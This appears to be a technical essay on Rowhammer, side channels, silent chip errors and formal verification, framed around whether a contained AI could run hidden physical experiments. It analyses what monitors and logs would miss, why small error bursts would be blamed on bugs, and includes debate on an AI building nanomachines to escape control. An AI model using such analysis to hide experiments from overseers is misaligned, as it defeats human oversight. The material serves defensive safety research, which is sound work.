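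Language models have had clearer success with software measurements. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SCAgent, a system that looks for information leaks in the iPhone's operating system. A language model reads the system's documentation and suggests measurements that an ordinary app might use to learn what the user is doing. A second component rejects suggestions that contradict the documentation, need special permissions or can't distinguish one activity from another. The rejections go back to the model, which tries again.

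SCAgent found 39 kinds of measurement that nobody had reported before. Xu and colleagues used its measurements to identify which of 100 apps a person had open, with 98.1% accuracy. When they excluded every channel known from earlier research, the accuracy was still 95.0%, so a defender who had blocked all the published channels would have reduced it only slightly.

These leaks come from values and response times that the operating system exposes to apps. Xu and colleagues exclude power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, and say that extending the method to them would require new measurement methods, noise models and checks. The procedure does carry over. It makes an unreliable source of ideas useful by removing the bad ones with an easy test.

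Researchers have also tried using language models closer to the hardware. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes AgentSCA, in which a language model writes scripts for a physical side-channel attack and improves them using statistics from each test. *ProcReverser* (2026) uses several AI agents that run experiments on processors to work out their undocumented internal design.

AI systems can already do part of the characterisation, mainly deciding what to try next. GlitchLab's faults came from a known effect, on a bench that people had assembled. SCAgent's channels were new, but the phone's own software did the measuring. Neither result shows an AI discovering an unfamiliar physical effect, but both weaken the idea that months of human trial and error will always precede a short attack.

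### Whether chips are a special case

Even if the published attacks are a fair sample of experiments on chips, they may not be representative of experiments on other physical systems. Trials on chips are extremely fast, since a program can read memory millions of times a second and an attacker can record a hundred power traces in the same time. Feedback is exact, because a bit has either flipped or it hasn't, and the program that caused the flip can often check for it. If an experiment goes wrong, restarting the computer usually fixes the problem. The experimenter can also buy copies of most chips to practice on.

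Chips also have small physical safety margins. Manufacturers keep making memory cells smaller and packing them closer together, and Olgun and colleagues cite a 2020 study of thousands of chips that found newer generations more vulnerable to Rowhammer. Finally, tiny changes can have very large effects. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 137 billion bits, and changing one of them can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Bridges and chemical plants seem to have no comparable weakness.

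However, these advantages mostly help experimenters characterise and use an effect. Experimenters who can run a million trials a second still have to work out which trial to run. Even on chips, developing a new attack has often taken years, as it did with EUCLEAK and the acoustic attack on laptops.

Forum writers have argued about how quickly an AI could learn to exploit other kinds of physics, usually with nanotechnology as the example. Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligent AI with internet access could design self-replicating molecular machines and get someone to make the first ones. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* replies that this greatly underestimates the difficulty, because such machines would require focused physical research that is impossible today without leading laboratories run by people.

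The case for slow trials is that the necessary data don't exist yet. Most of what the AI would need to know is specific to the molecules in its design, and unrelated experiments don't provide it. Calculation can't easily supply it either. Forum writers who know quantum chemistry point out that exact methods work only for very small systems, and that the errors in faster approximations can be larger than the energy differences that matter. They expect years of laboratory work, whether a person or a machine directs it.

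Their opponents reply that an AI needs only one design that works. It can choose molecules and structures that are unusually easy to predict, so it doesn't have to predict how every molecule behaves. Engineers routinely build pipes that deliver water, although nobody can predict the detailed motion of the turbulent water inside them. An AI might also extract far more from existing data than people do. In the 1500s, somebody might have said that nobody would ever know what the sun is made of because nobody could go there to take a sample, but scientists later worked it out from sunlight.

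Defenders of slow trials accept the pipe example, but answer that finding a reliable design usually takes a lot of experimentation, as it did with the transistor. Experiments on a finished chip are fast because several generations of engineers and materials scientists did the slow ones first.

Rowhammer offers some evidence for both sides. Memory is one of the most thoroughly studied products in the world, yet nobody can calculate which cells in a new module will flip. If prediction is that hard for a mass-produced device, it is probably harder for a molecular machine that nobody has built. But an attacker needs only one useful flip, just as the AI would need only one workable design. The attacker finds that flip by trial and error, however, and trial and error is slow in chemistry.

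If each round of an experiment depends on a laboratory that takes three days to deliver a sample, the AI gets about 120 rounds a year. An attacker measuring a chip's power consumption gets that many in just over a second. Running thousands of samples in parallel would help only with questions the experimenter already knew to ask when the round began.

Slow trials would also give people more chances to notice the research, at least while people run the laboratories. The post on nanobots concludes that an AI's operators could delay such a project for years with a little cooperation from the rest of the world. One of its critics thinks this relies too much on how experiments work now. An AI could plan a whole series of tests in advance, so that nobody has to send it the results between steps. Automation could also reduce the number of people involved. The critic's example is a machine that turns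 a DNA sequence received by email into biological material within a day or two, with nobody working at the bench.

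## What a coarse model or an operator would record

Whether people would notice an experiment depends on what they record. A coarse model that includes only people, equipment, energy and goods would show no change when a program on a rented graphics card starts flipping bits. An operator who reads the card's ordinary logs might find some memory errors. A monitor that counts how often each row of memory is activated could raise an alarm before the first bit flips.

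The table compares these three observers, assuming the experiment takes place within their reach.

| Experiment | Coarse model | Ordinary machine logs | Monitor built for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | Nothing | Memory errors if ECC is on, perhaps a crash | Rows that open unusually often |
| Power analysis with a probe | An instrument bought, a device opened | Many requests to encrypt or sign | Tamper sensors, if the device has any |
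| Power analysis by software | Nothing | Heavy encryption | Constant reading of an energy counter |
| Fault injection by hand | Someone at the machine with the case open | Crashes, restarts, damaged files | Light or voltage sensors, a check of each result |
| Voltage faults from software | Nothing | A low voltage setting, crashes | A check of each result |
| Listening for radio waves or sound | A receiver nearby | Odd messages, if the attacker sends any | Nothing, if the attacker only listens |
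| Covert channel | A receiver nearby | Busy memory or fans | A sensor that looks for hidden signals |

The software experiments are hard to detect from energy use in a coarse model. A memory module draws a few watts, while a large data centre draws many megawatts. A program that hammers memory also usually replaces other work that would have used power. Detecting these experiments is therefore left to the operator and the monitor.

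### Memory errors that nobody caused

An operator who finds memory errors in a log has to decide whether they are evidence of an attack, because memory also makes errors without an attacker. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder et al., 2009) reports 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours for each megabit of memory in Google's servers, measured over two and a half years. For a one-gigabyte module, that is 1,800 to 5,000 errors a year on average. But only a little over 8% of modules had any errors in a given year, so the affected ones must have averaged roughly ten times as many.

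*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) collects newer figures. ByteDance counted 0.07 errors per memory device per month in 100,000 servers with DDR4. Huawei counted 35 per device per month, 500 times as many, in the stacked HBM2 memory of 15,000 specialised processors. These studies cover different machines and may count repeated errors from one faulty cell differently, so the low DDR4 figure doesn't show that memory has become thousands of times more reliable since 2009.

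Errors that ECC can't repair are rarer, but large clusters still have them regularly. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 GPUs, such errors interrupted the job 72 times in 54 days, or once every 18 hours for the cluster and once every 34 years for each GPU. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports 63,253 GPU errors of all kinds on the Delta supercomputer. At that rate, each of its computers would log about 130 a year.

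To see how much a small experiment would add, suppose a fleet has a million memory devices that make errors at ByteDance's rate. In a year it logs

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.07 \times 12 = 840{,}000$$

errors. Now suppose an experimenter searches one device for weak cells and causes 100 logged errors in a week, about as many as GPUThor's search caused with ECC on. The yearly total rises by 0.012%. Even if errors struck independently, chance alone would typically move the total by about 900, so nobody could find the experiment in it. On the device itself, however, 100 errors in a week is about 6,000 times the average.

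An operator who counts errors per device would probably notice this burst but wouldn't know the cause, because faulty devices produce similar bursts. In Google's data from 2009, 100 errors would have been unremarkable for an affected module. At Huawei's HBM2 rate, an average device would take about three months to produce that many.

The logs are also incomplete. DDR5 and newer stacked memory repair some errors inside the chip, before the rest of the computer can record them. This can backfire, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cerberus*. A simple code that can repair one wrong bit may respond to two wrong bits by flipping a third. They cite an earlier estimate that this happens to about 45% of double errors, and that the computer's own ECC then mistakes about 55% of the resulting triple errors for single ones. About a quarter of double errors would then end as wrong data, with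 only a routine correction in the log. (DDR5 limits how far a wrong correction can spread, which reduces the risk.)

Memory makers also reveal little about their built-in Rowhammer defences, so an operator can't judge how close the memory came to failing. *Stop! Hammer time*, by Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues, argues that the makers' large customers should challenge this practice.

### Processors that give wrong results

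Processors make errors too, and many of these leave no log entry. In *silent data corruption*, a chip computes a wrong result and the program keeps running without reporting an error. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 in every million processors at Google cause it, because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms. Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices.

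Google's known bad processors produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. For defective AI accelerators running real training jobs, the median was 916,000. Earlier in 2025, Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues noted in *Veritas* that there were no public data on how often programs in large fleets give corrupted results. Google's figures provide some of that data.

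They also change Dalrymple's estimate of how many errors an AI might encounter during training. He counted only memory faults and arrived at between 0.0002 and 0.06 for a run the size of GPT-3's. If one accelerator in a thousand is defective and errs at Google's median rate, a run of 1 to 3 million device-hours would have

$$0.001 \times \frac{916{,}000}{10^9} \times (1 \text{ to } 3 \text{ million}) \approx 0.9 \text{ to } 2.7$$

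wrong outputs. This is rough, because the median bad chip may not be typical of the average and operators remove the bad chips they find. The errors would also still contain no virology, so Dalrymple's bet looks as safe as before. But error-correcting memory would not prevent them, because they happen in the processor.

Operators usually replace a suspect chip without learning what went wrong. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the manufacturer, which can't reproduce the fault in 36% of those cases. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at ByteDance tend to blame the software first and can spend days or weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist. If an experiment caused a few wrong results, operators would probably attribute them to a bug or a bad part.

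Replacing the memory module would still make the experimenter's earlier measurements useless, because weak cells differ from one module to the next. An operator can therefore interrupt a Rowhammer experiment without suspecting that one is under way.

### Monitors for defective chips

Large companies monitor their machines for silent corruption, and their results suggest how well an operator might detect an experiment. Meta's Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Both test for lasting defects, so a healthy module that someone hammered for a minute last week would most likely pass. Hardware Sentinel instead analyzes software failures for patterns that point to a particular processor core. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing-based methods by 41%, and it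 might detect the crashes from a clumsy attack.

Tests miss many defects. On one Google platform, a few days of testing before machines entered service found only 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. Investigations of crashes and other suspicious events found 49%, and checks built into important software found 10%. ByteDance's standard tests missed more than 60% of its defective GPUs. One reason is that defective GPUs fail at very different rates. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the calculations that had gone wrong, some GPUs failed every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts.

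False alarms are harder to measure. The closest estimate is the 36% of returned chips in which the manufacturer found nothing wrong. This is probably too high, because some of those chips had real defects that appeared only under Google's workloads, and others were healthy chips that Google returned together with a faulty one.

After an anomaly, ByteDance's SDCHunter system divides the training cluster into two groups and runs the same calculation on identical data in both. The results should match to the last bit, so any difference points to faulty hardware, and further comparisons trace the fault to one GPU. SDCHunter has handled 40 incidents and cut diagnosis time from days to under an hour.

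This method requires deterministic training, which some of Dalrymple's commenters doubted a laboratory could achieve. ByteDance achieved it in production, changing the time per training step by no more than 0.01%. This supports Dalrymple's view that determinism is practical, although ByteDance did it to make results repeatable, and his sandbox would also have to deny the AI a clock. Comparing results between groups could also detect a program that flips bits in one group's memory, a use he didn't emphasise. The other group's memory has different weak cells, so the results would no longer match. However, SDCHunter starts its comparison only after somebody notices a problem, and comparing results can't reveal an experiment that only measures power or sound.

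### Alarms for Rowhammer

Rowhammer has a more specific symptom than a defective chip, because the attacking program has to open the same few rows very often. ANVIL, a research system from 2016, looks for this symptom using performance counters that processors already contain. If programs access main memory unusually often, ANVIL samples the addresses to check whether they are repeatedly in the same rows. If they are, it reads the neighbouring rows, which restores their charge.

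A false alarm in ANVIL causes only a few unnecessary reads. The same false alarm would do much more harm if it made a safety system stop the program or report an attack, so a detector that works well for protecting memory may not work well for catching experimenters.

ECC can also serve as an alarm. During GPUThor's search for usable flips, ECC detected 94 of the 95 errors it couldn't repair, but the attack needed only the one it missed. An operator who responded to the first few alarms would probably have stopped the search. *SoK* (2022), a survey of Rowhammer on ordinary operating systems, finds that every category of defence has limits on both the security it can guarantee and the computers it suits.

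Ordinary programs can hammer memory too, which is the main difficulty for a detector that counts activations. Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues (2022), in *MOESI-prime*, found this by accident while studying memory traffic on a type of server that a major cloud provider uses. They recorded the commands going to one memory module while the server ran two common workloads, memcached (which keeps frequently used data in memory) and terasort (which sorts large amounts of data). Within 64 milliseconds, memcached activated a single row more than 20,000 times and terasort nearly 40,000 times. The most vulnerable memory of the time could start to flip bits at 20,000 activations.

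Neither program was doing anything unusual. The server had two processors, and its method of keeping their copies of shared data consistent caused many unnecessary reads and writes to the same rows. Loughlin and colleagues don't report any bit flips, and most memory tolerates more than 20,000 activations, but a detector set to that level would have flagged both programs. The researchers needed an instrument attached to the memory to discover the problem, although the provider had been running such servers all along.

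Simulations support the same conclusion. *HammerSim* examined memory traffic from two collections of scientific and graph-processing programs. On average, it counted about 20,000 cases in which a row passed 45,000 activations, the paper's threshold for DDR4. However, the programs never hammered a row from both sides, and no bits flipped under realistic settings.

The team then made the simulated memory so weak that a single activation could flip a bit, and ran 13 ordinary programs on it. Bits flipped in all 13, but only three programs crashed. The other ten ran to the end, and at least two of those passed their own checks because the flips hadn't affected the answer. The test was artificial, but it shows that a program can finish normally on badly corrupted memory, so crashes are an unreliable way to detect bit flips.

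### Forbidding what the model can't bound

One reply is that a conservative model can reject any action whose effects it can't bound, so it doesn't have to detect the experiment. For several of the experiments in the table, this would block little that people need to do. Few people need to open a server, and few programs need to change the processor's voltage or read its energy counters thousands of times a second. Intel and Linux have already restricted voltage changes and access to the counters.

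Reading memory is different because every program does it. Taken literally, the rule would forbid running any program on memory whose weak cells nobody has fully measured, including the program that checks the AI's plans. It would also forbid refreshing the memory, because refreshing opens rows too.

A more practical rule would limit how often programs may open each row. *BlockHammer* (2021) describes a memory controller that tracks these openings and slows access to any row that might reach a dangerous rate. The controller doesn't need a description of the memory's internal workings, but someone has to specify which rate is dangerous.

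That number is hard to obtain. Manufacturers don't disclose it, so Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoRD*, tested 212 DDR4 chips and measured the threshold of nearly 318,000 rows 1,000 times each. The lowest threshold in a chip changed by at least 21% over time. The weakest row in one measurement could rank 213th in another. Measuring every row of a chip thousands of times under different conditions can take months.

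If an operator measures a lowest threshold of 20,000 activations and subtracts 21% as a safety margin, programs may open each row 15,800 times in 64 milliseconds, about 1.2% of the number of times the hardware could open it. Most programs probably stay well below that limit. Terasort would have to open its busiest row less than half as often, which might slow it down but wouldn't make it useless. So a conservative rule looks practical for Rowhammer alone.

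Flips could still happen under this rule. A 21% margin prevented every flip that Olgun and colleagues saw in their 1,000 rounds, but later rounds could be worse. They also modelled an operator who uses a single measurement with no margin and relies on simple ECC to repair occasional flips. In the worst module, ECC would fail about once every 14,200 hours, or 19 months. If the system also checked all its memory every 65 hours or so and gave a large margin to any row that had already flipped, ECC would fail about once every 18.4 million hours, or 2,100 years. Dalrymple's scheme allows a small risk, so that rate might be acceptable under it for one module. But with 100,000 such modules, all in use at the limit, one would still fail about every eight days.

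A limit on activations also covers only effects that depend on the number of activations. In 2022, the year before researchers published RowPress, a model with a strict limit would have allowed a program that used RowPress, which can work with a single activation. To cover undiscovered effects, the rule would have to limit a quantity nobody has identified, so the only safe choice would be to forbid the reads altogether.

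An operator could instead run every important calculation on two machines and compare the results. This would catch flips from both Rowhammer and RowPress without anyone needing to know the cause, unless the same bits flipped on both machines. It takes about twice the computing power, and Mitra and colleagues consider duplication too expensive for ordinary data-centre chips. It might be worthwhile for the program that approves or rejects an AI's plans, since that program is only a small part of the computing and a single wrong bit there could matter most.

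## Whether a model can be extended to include the physics

The builders of a coarse model could try to add the physics it leaves out instead of working around it with monitors and limits. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Provably safe systems*, has proposed such an extension for memory chips. He expects a full solution to Rowhammer to need a formal model of the chip that includes its electromagnetic and material physics. Engineers could use the model to prove which patterns of memory access are dangerous. Software could then translate any program into an equivalent one that provably never produces those patterns.

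Omohundro defended the idea in 2024, in an online exchange about the limits of formal verification. He argued that physicists already have a theory that fits every experiment at the energies of ordinary life, and that engineers have well-tested models of larger things. Nor does a proof have to follow every electron. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring of stiffness $k$ conserves its energy $E$, so its distance from the resting point can never exceed

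$$|x| \le \sqrt{\frac{2E}{k}}$$

That holds for all time, and nobody has to calculate the weight's path. He added that engineers can design new systems to allow proofs about them, which is easier than verifying existing ones.

One critic accepted that a program can carry a proof that it behaves as intended, but not a proof that it harms nothing else. A proof that the program never triggers an unknown bug in some old database server on the internet would have to describe that server. This is a strong objection to proving an AI's actions harmless, but a weaker one to Omohundro's narrower aim of protecting particular infrastructure, because the model then mainly has to describe that infrastructure.

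Another critic doubted that anyone can connect the levels of physics reliably enough. The critic argued that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres and semiconductors, often get them from measurements, and overbuild to suppress effects they can't model. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen ice, the critic said, couldn't work out how water freezes under high pressure. A commenter who had worked in molecular simulation replied that physicists usually know what each approximation leaves out, but probably agreed with the critic about formal verification.

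The difficulty with memory chips is getting from accepted laws of physics to premises about a particular chip that are reliable enough for a proof. Omohundro also relayed a forecast that AI systems would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. They have since gone well beyond that level, so finding the proofs is now a smaller obstacle than choosing the premises.

### A Rowhammer model without the physics

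Berger and Naseredini have built a formal model of Rowhammer by leaving nearly all of the physics out. In the usual definition of a programming language, reading a location returns a value and does nothing else:

$$\text{read}: \text{Loc} \times \text{Memory} \to \text{Val}$$

In their version it returns a probability distribution over pairs, each made up of a value and a whole memory:

$$\text{read}: \text{Loc} \times \text{Memory} \to \text{Dist}(\text{Val} \times \text{Memory})$$

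In the extended model, reading a location can either leave memory unchanged or flip bits near that location. Writing can do the same, and the rest of the language stays the same.

Suppose a program sets $x$ to 1 and then adds 1 to a neighbouring location $y$ forever. By the usual definition, $x$ stays 1. If each access to $y$ has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting $x$, the chance that $x$ survives a million accesses is

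$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 37\%$$

Flips can also change which instructions run. A program might copy $y$ into $x$, compare the two, and run some code only if they differ. Ordinarily that code never runs, but a flip between the copy and the comparison can make it run.

The model assumes flips happen only during accesses and only within a "blast radius", a set of locations around the one the program accessed. It also assumes the chance of a flip doesn't depend on earlier accesses or on time. Berger and Naseredini prove that if all the locations a program uses lie outside one another's blast radius, the program behaves exactly as it would on a machine without faults. Its data, remaining instructions and sequence of accesses are the same after any number of steps. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked the result.

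The theorem holds without any assumption about flip probabilities, even if every access corrupts everything within range. A second result shows that separation adds no leaks of secret data, though a program that copies a secret into a public variable still leaks it.

In real memory, earlier accesses matter because the damage builds up over thousands of activations. This probably doesn't affect the theorem much, since it already allows the worst to happen at every access, and Berger and Naseredini expect the proof to carry over to faults that depend on history. The assumption about distance is much more important. Manufacturers don't publish where rows lie, and someone has to measure the blast radius of each device. If the radius is three rows, as in the paper's example, each row of data needs two empty rows after it, so two thirds of the memory goes unused. The theorem also covers only the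 program's own accesses, so other programs on the machine must also access only rows far enough from its data.

### Models of leakage in cryptography

Cryptographers have used simplified physical models for longer, mainly to defend against side channels. One defence, masking, can replace a secret bit $a$ with two random shares, $a_0$ and $a_1$, such that $a = a_0 \oplus a_1$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its inputs differ. Each share on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

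In 2003 Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner introduced the probing model, a simplification in which the attacker can read the exact values on up to $t$ wires of the circuit instead of measuring its power consumption. A design is secure if no choice of $t$ wires reveals anything about the secret. Designers can prove this without mentioning current or voltage.

Suppose a circuit has to compute $ab$, which is 1 only if both secret bits are 1. With two shares for each bit and a fresh random bit $r$, it can compute

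$$c_0 = a_0b_0 \oplus r$$

$$c_1 = ((r \oplus a_0b_1) \oplus a_1b_0) \oplus a_1b_1$$

Combining $c_0$ and $c_1$ gives $ab$. Every partial sum contains $r$, and each product mixes two independent random shares, so an attacker who reads any single wire learns nothing about $a$ or $b$.

This proof assumes that each wire takes only one value during the calculation. In a real chip, signals arrive at different times, and a wire may switch several times before it settles. Engineers call the temporary values glitches. If $r$ arrives late and its wire still holds a 0, the last gate briefly outputs

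$$a_0b_1 \oplus a_1b_0 \oplus a_1b_1 = ab \oplus a_0b_0$$

The product $a_0b_0$ is 1 a quarter of the time. The glitch is therefore 1 a quarter of the time if $ab$ is 0, and three quarters of the time if $ab$ is 1. An attacker can find this difference by averaging power traces.

In 2005 Stefan Mangard and colleagues manufactured a chip with one unprotected AES circuit and two masked ones. The masked circuits should have been secure in theory, but they leaked too, because of glitches. Researchers have since extended the probing model to include glitches, but they could add this missing physics only after someone had found it.

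In 2004, Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin tried to state the physical assumptions as axioms. One is that only computation leaks information, so data that sits unused in memory stays secret. Another is that the leak depends on the device and the chosen measurement. They also assume that a component leaks the same information whatever the machine does before or afterwards, and that anyone who knew the machine's internal state could efficiently compute what leaks.

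Rowhammer casts doubt on the axiom about computation, because an attacker can use it to learn a secret while no program is computing with that secret. Whether a memory cell flips depends partly on the data stored around it, and Berger and Naseredini cite an attack, RAMBleed, that uses this to read memory.

### Rules that later experiments broke

Rowhammer defences also rely on rules about which cells an access can disturb and under what conditions. These rules came from experiments, and later experiments have contradicted several of them.

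| Effect | Assumption it broke | What experiments showed |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Double (2022) | Only the rows next to a hammered row are at risk | Accesses at two different distances together flip bits beyond the nearest rows |
| RowPress (2023) | The number of activations measures the danger | A row that stays open flips bits after far fewer activations |
| ColumnDisturb (2025) | Damage stays within a few rows | One row can disturb cells in up to 3,072 rows |

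Half-Double complicates defences because refreshing a row also activates it, so a defence that keeps refreshing a hammered row's nearest neighbours also hammers the rows beyond them. Some newer designs refresh two rows on each side of the hammered row.

ColumnDisturb works through the wires that run along the columns of the memory. Opening a row changes the voltage on these wires, which disturbs other cells attached to them. The wires connect to cells throughout a block of about a thousand rows, and the blocks on either side share some of them. *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 216 DDR4 chips and four stacked-memory chips, which found the effect in DDR4 from all three major manufacturers.

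Only one of the modules Yüksel and colleagues tested had such flips within the normal refresh window, after 63.6 milliseconds. In the others, refreshing normally prevents them. But bits in chips from newer manufacturing generations flipped up to five times sooner than in older ones, and the researchers expect future chips to be more vulnerable. Refreshing all the memory often enough to prevent these flips would cut a system's throughput by 42% and raise its energy use by 68%. Refreshing only the rows at risk would reduce the throughput loss to about 12% and the energy increase to about 18%.

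With ColumnDisturb, the separation that Berger and Naseredini proved sound would leave almost all of a module's memory unused. If an access can disturb its own block of 1,024 rows and the block on either side, rows that must not disturb one another have to be two blocks apart. Only one row in 2,048 could then hold data, and a 16-gigabyte module would store 8 megabytes. This is a worst case, since bits in most chips today don't flip that quickly. A less wasteful layout would leave one empty block between programs, but a program might then damage its own data. The theorem still holds, because it makes no assumption about the shape of the region an access can disturb.

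Designers also leave out effects they already know about. Another survey titled *SoK*, by Michael Jaemin Kim and colleagues, classifies 48 hardware defences partly by whether they consider only basic Rowhammer, Rowhammer and Half-Double, or those two and RowPress. Its scale doesn't include ColumnDisturb. It also notes that attackers have often broken a group of defences whose designers had tested them without proving a bound. This is a good reason to want proofs, provided their assumptions include the known effects.

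### Simulations and real chips

A detailed physical simulation might in principle predict effects like these before anyone finds them in a chip, but so far simulations have had trouble with effects that were already known. *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (Luo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2025) compared the best published simulations with 96 DDR4 chips of 12 types. The simulations had ruled out flips from 0 to 1 for hammering from both sides, but in real chips these flips appeared first, after about 25% fewer activations on average than flips from 1 to 0. For RowPress from one side, the simulations predicted flips in both directions, but the chips showed overwhelmingly flips from 1 to 0.

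Luo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the simulations lacked a mechanism or their method for working out the cell layout had failed. A year later, *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* traced the differences largely to the simulations.

It also reports an error in the older simulations. They predicted that holding a row open slightly longer would at first make some flips harder to cause, because two kinds of leakage partly cancel. In real chips, these flips needed steadily fewer activations the longer the row stayed open. Someone who set a safety limit from the simulations might have treated slightly longer openings as harmless.

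The updated simulations match the chips on this point if the simulated silicon has a low enough density of one kind of defect. The researchers also measured specially made test transistors to explain why RowPress caused no flips from 0 to 1, and found that the relevant leakage was too weak at normal operating voltages.

The researchers had the chip results before they adjusted the simulations, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. They did check that few cells flip both ways, as they should if the position of a defect decides which way a cell flips. On average, only 1.5% to 6.8% of the vulnerable positions in a module flipped both ways.

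These defects arise during manufacturing and differ from cell to cell. The simulations can therefore explain why certain kinds of flips occur, but they can't predict which cells in a new module will flip. The paper concludes that experiments on real chips remain critical, and it leaves ColumnDisturb to later work. A complete physical model of the kind Omohundro wants would need either a map of the defects in every chip or the assumption that any cell might be among the weakest.

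### Counting every activation

In 2024 JEDEC, the organisation that sets memory standards, added an optional feature to DDR5 called Per Row Activation Counting (PRAC), which gives every row its own counter. Older built-in defences tracked only some rows and could miss dangerous ones. When a row's count gets too high, the chip sends an alert, and the memory controller pauses for at least 350 nanoseconds while the chip refreshes the rows at risk.

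The standard lets manufacturers decide when to send the alert, and some choices can leave the chip open to attack. Panopticon, the Microsoft design that inspired PRAC, puts a row in a queue when its count reaches a limit, but the queue doesn't store the count. In *MOAT*, Qureshi and Qazi (2024) found that an attacker could fill the queue with eight rows and keep hammering the last one. With the limit set to 128 activations, the attacker could activate that row about 1,150 times before the chip dealt with it.

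Their own design, MOAT, sends an alert when any row reaches 64 activations. The standard allows a few more activations between alerts, which an attacker can use to raise one row's count further. Qureshi and Qazi calculate that the count can reach 99 at worst. They consider it impractical to protect memory whose bits flip after fewer than 50 activations, whereas *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (2024) finds that PRAC can be secure even when bits flip after only 20.

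Researchers disagree more about how much PRAC slows a system down. Qureshi and Qazi report an average slowdown of 0.28% for their design, MOAT. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated another PRAC design in *Loaded Dice* and found slowdowns of 2.2% with slow DDR5 memory and 14% with fast memory. Most of their slowdown occurs because updating the counters makes every row take longer to close, a delay that MOAT's figure probably leaves out. Samsung estimates that the counters also take up about 9% of the chip's core area. Woo and colleagues are unsure whether manufacturers will adopt PRAC in DDR5.

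PRAC also created a new side channel. Woo and Saileshwar (2025), in *When Mitigations Backfire*, point out that an alert delays every program that uses the same memory channel. In their simulations, a memory access by a program on another processor core took 545 nanoseconds on average during the shortest kind of alert, and 1,669 during the longest. Two programs could use these delays to send each other 11,000 to 41,000 bits a second.

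If the programs also share a memory row, the receiver can work out how many times the sender has activated it. Suppose the alert comes at 500 activations. If the receiver activates the row once and notices a delay, the sender must have activated it 499 times. Woo and Saileshwar used this method to extract bits of an AES key in fewer than 200 encryptions, from a version of AES already known to be vulnerable to such attacks.

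PRAC thus protects the contents of memory but makes its timing depend on what programs read. A model used only to prove that no bits flip would miss this dependence. Woo and Saileshwar propose pausing memory at fixed intervals instead, often enough that no row can trigger an alert. For memory whose bits flip after 1,024 activations, this slows programs by 3.4% on average.

### Margins, bounds and simpler hardware

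Even without an accurate model, engineers can leave a wide margin. The lowest published Rowhammer threshold is about 4,800 activations. MOAT's limit of 99 is 48 times lower, which should cover weak cells that testers missed and the variation over time that Olgun and colleagues measured. But a margin in activations gives little protection against RowPress. Qureshi and Qazi exclude RowPress and suggest that manufacturers can deal with it by changing the circuits.

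A bound can also hold without exact physics, as with the weight on the spring. Woo and colleagues propose a defence called PrISM that needs no counters in the rows. It records a random 7 of every 72 activations and remembers them for 41 rounds. If an attacker activates a row once in every round, the chance that the row appears in this record is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{7}{72}\right)^{41} \approx 98.5\%$$

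PrISM gives a row an extra refresh if it appears again. Ordinary programs rarely trigger this, so PrISM slows them by only 0.2% on average for memory that flips after 500 activations. The calculation does not model the memory's electronics, but the defence still assumes a rule about how flips occur. Woo and colleagues put RowPress and ColumnDisturb outside their main threat model.

Bounds like these depend on a few physical assumptions that people can state and test. This is an advantage over a detailed simulation, which may depend on dozens of settings. When ColumnDisturb appeared, anyone using Berger and Naseredini's theorem could see that the blast radius was the assumption to change. But before 2025, they would have had little reason to choose a radius of a thousand rows.

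Simpler hardware would reduce the number of effects the model has to cover. Berger and Naseredini trace Rowhammer to the economic pressure to pack memory cells closely together. A processor's cache uses six transistors per bit instead of the one transistor and capacitor used in main memory, so it has no small stored charge for a neighbouring row to drain. Engineers could run the program that checks an AI's plans using only this kind of memory for data and read-only memory for instructions, and compare its results with those of a second machine. The model would still have to cover voltage faults and defective processors, but it could leave out Rowhammer, RowPress and ColumnDisturb. This looks affordable for a small checking program, but not for the AI systems that write the plans, which need far more memory than a cache can hold.
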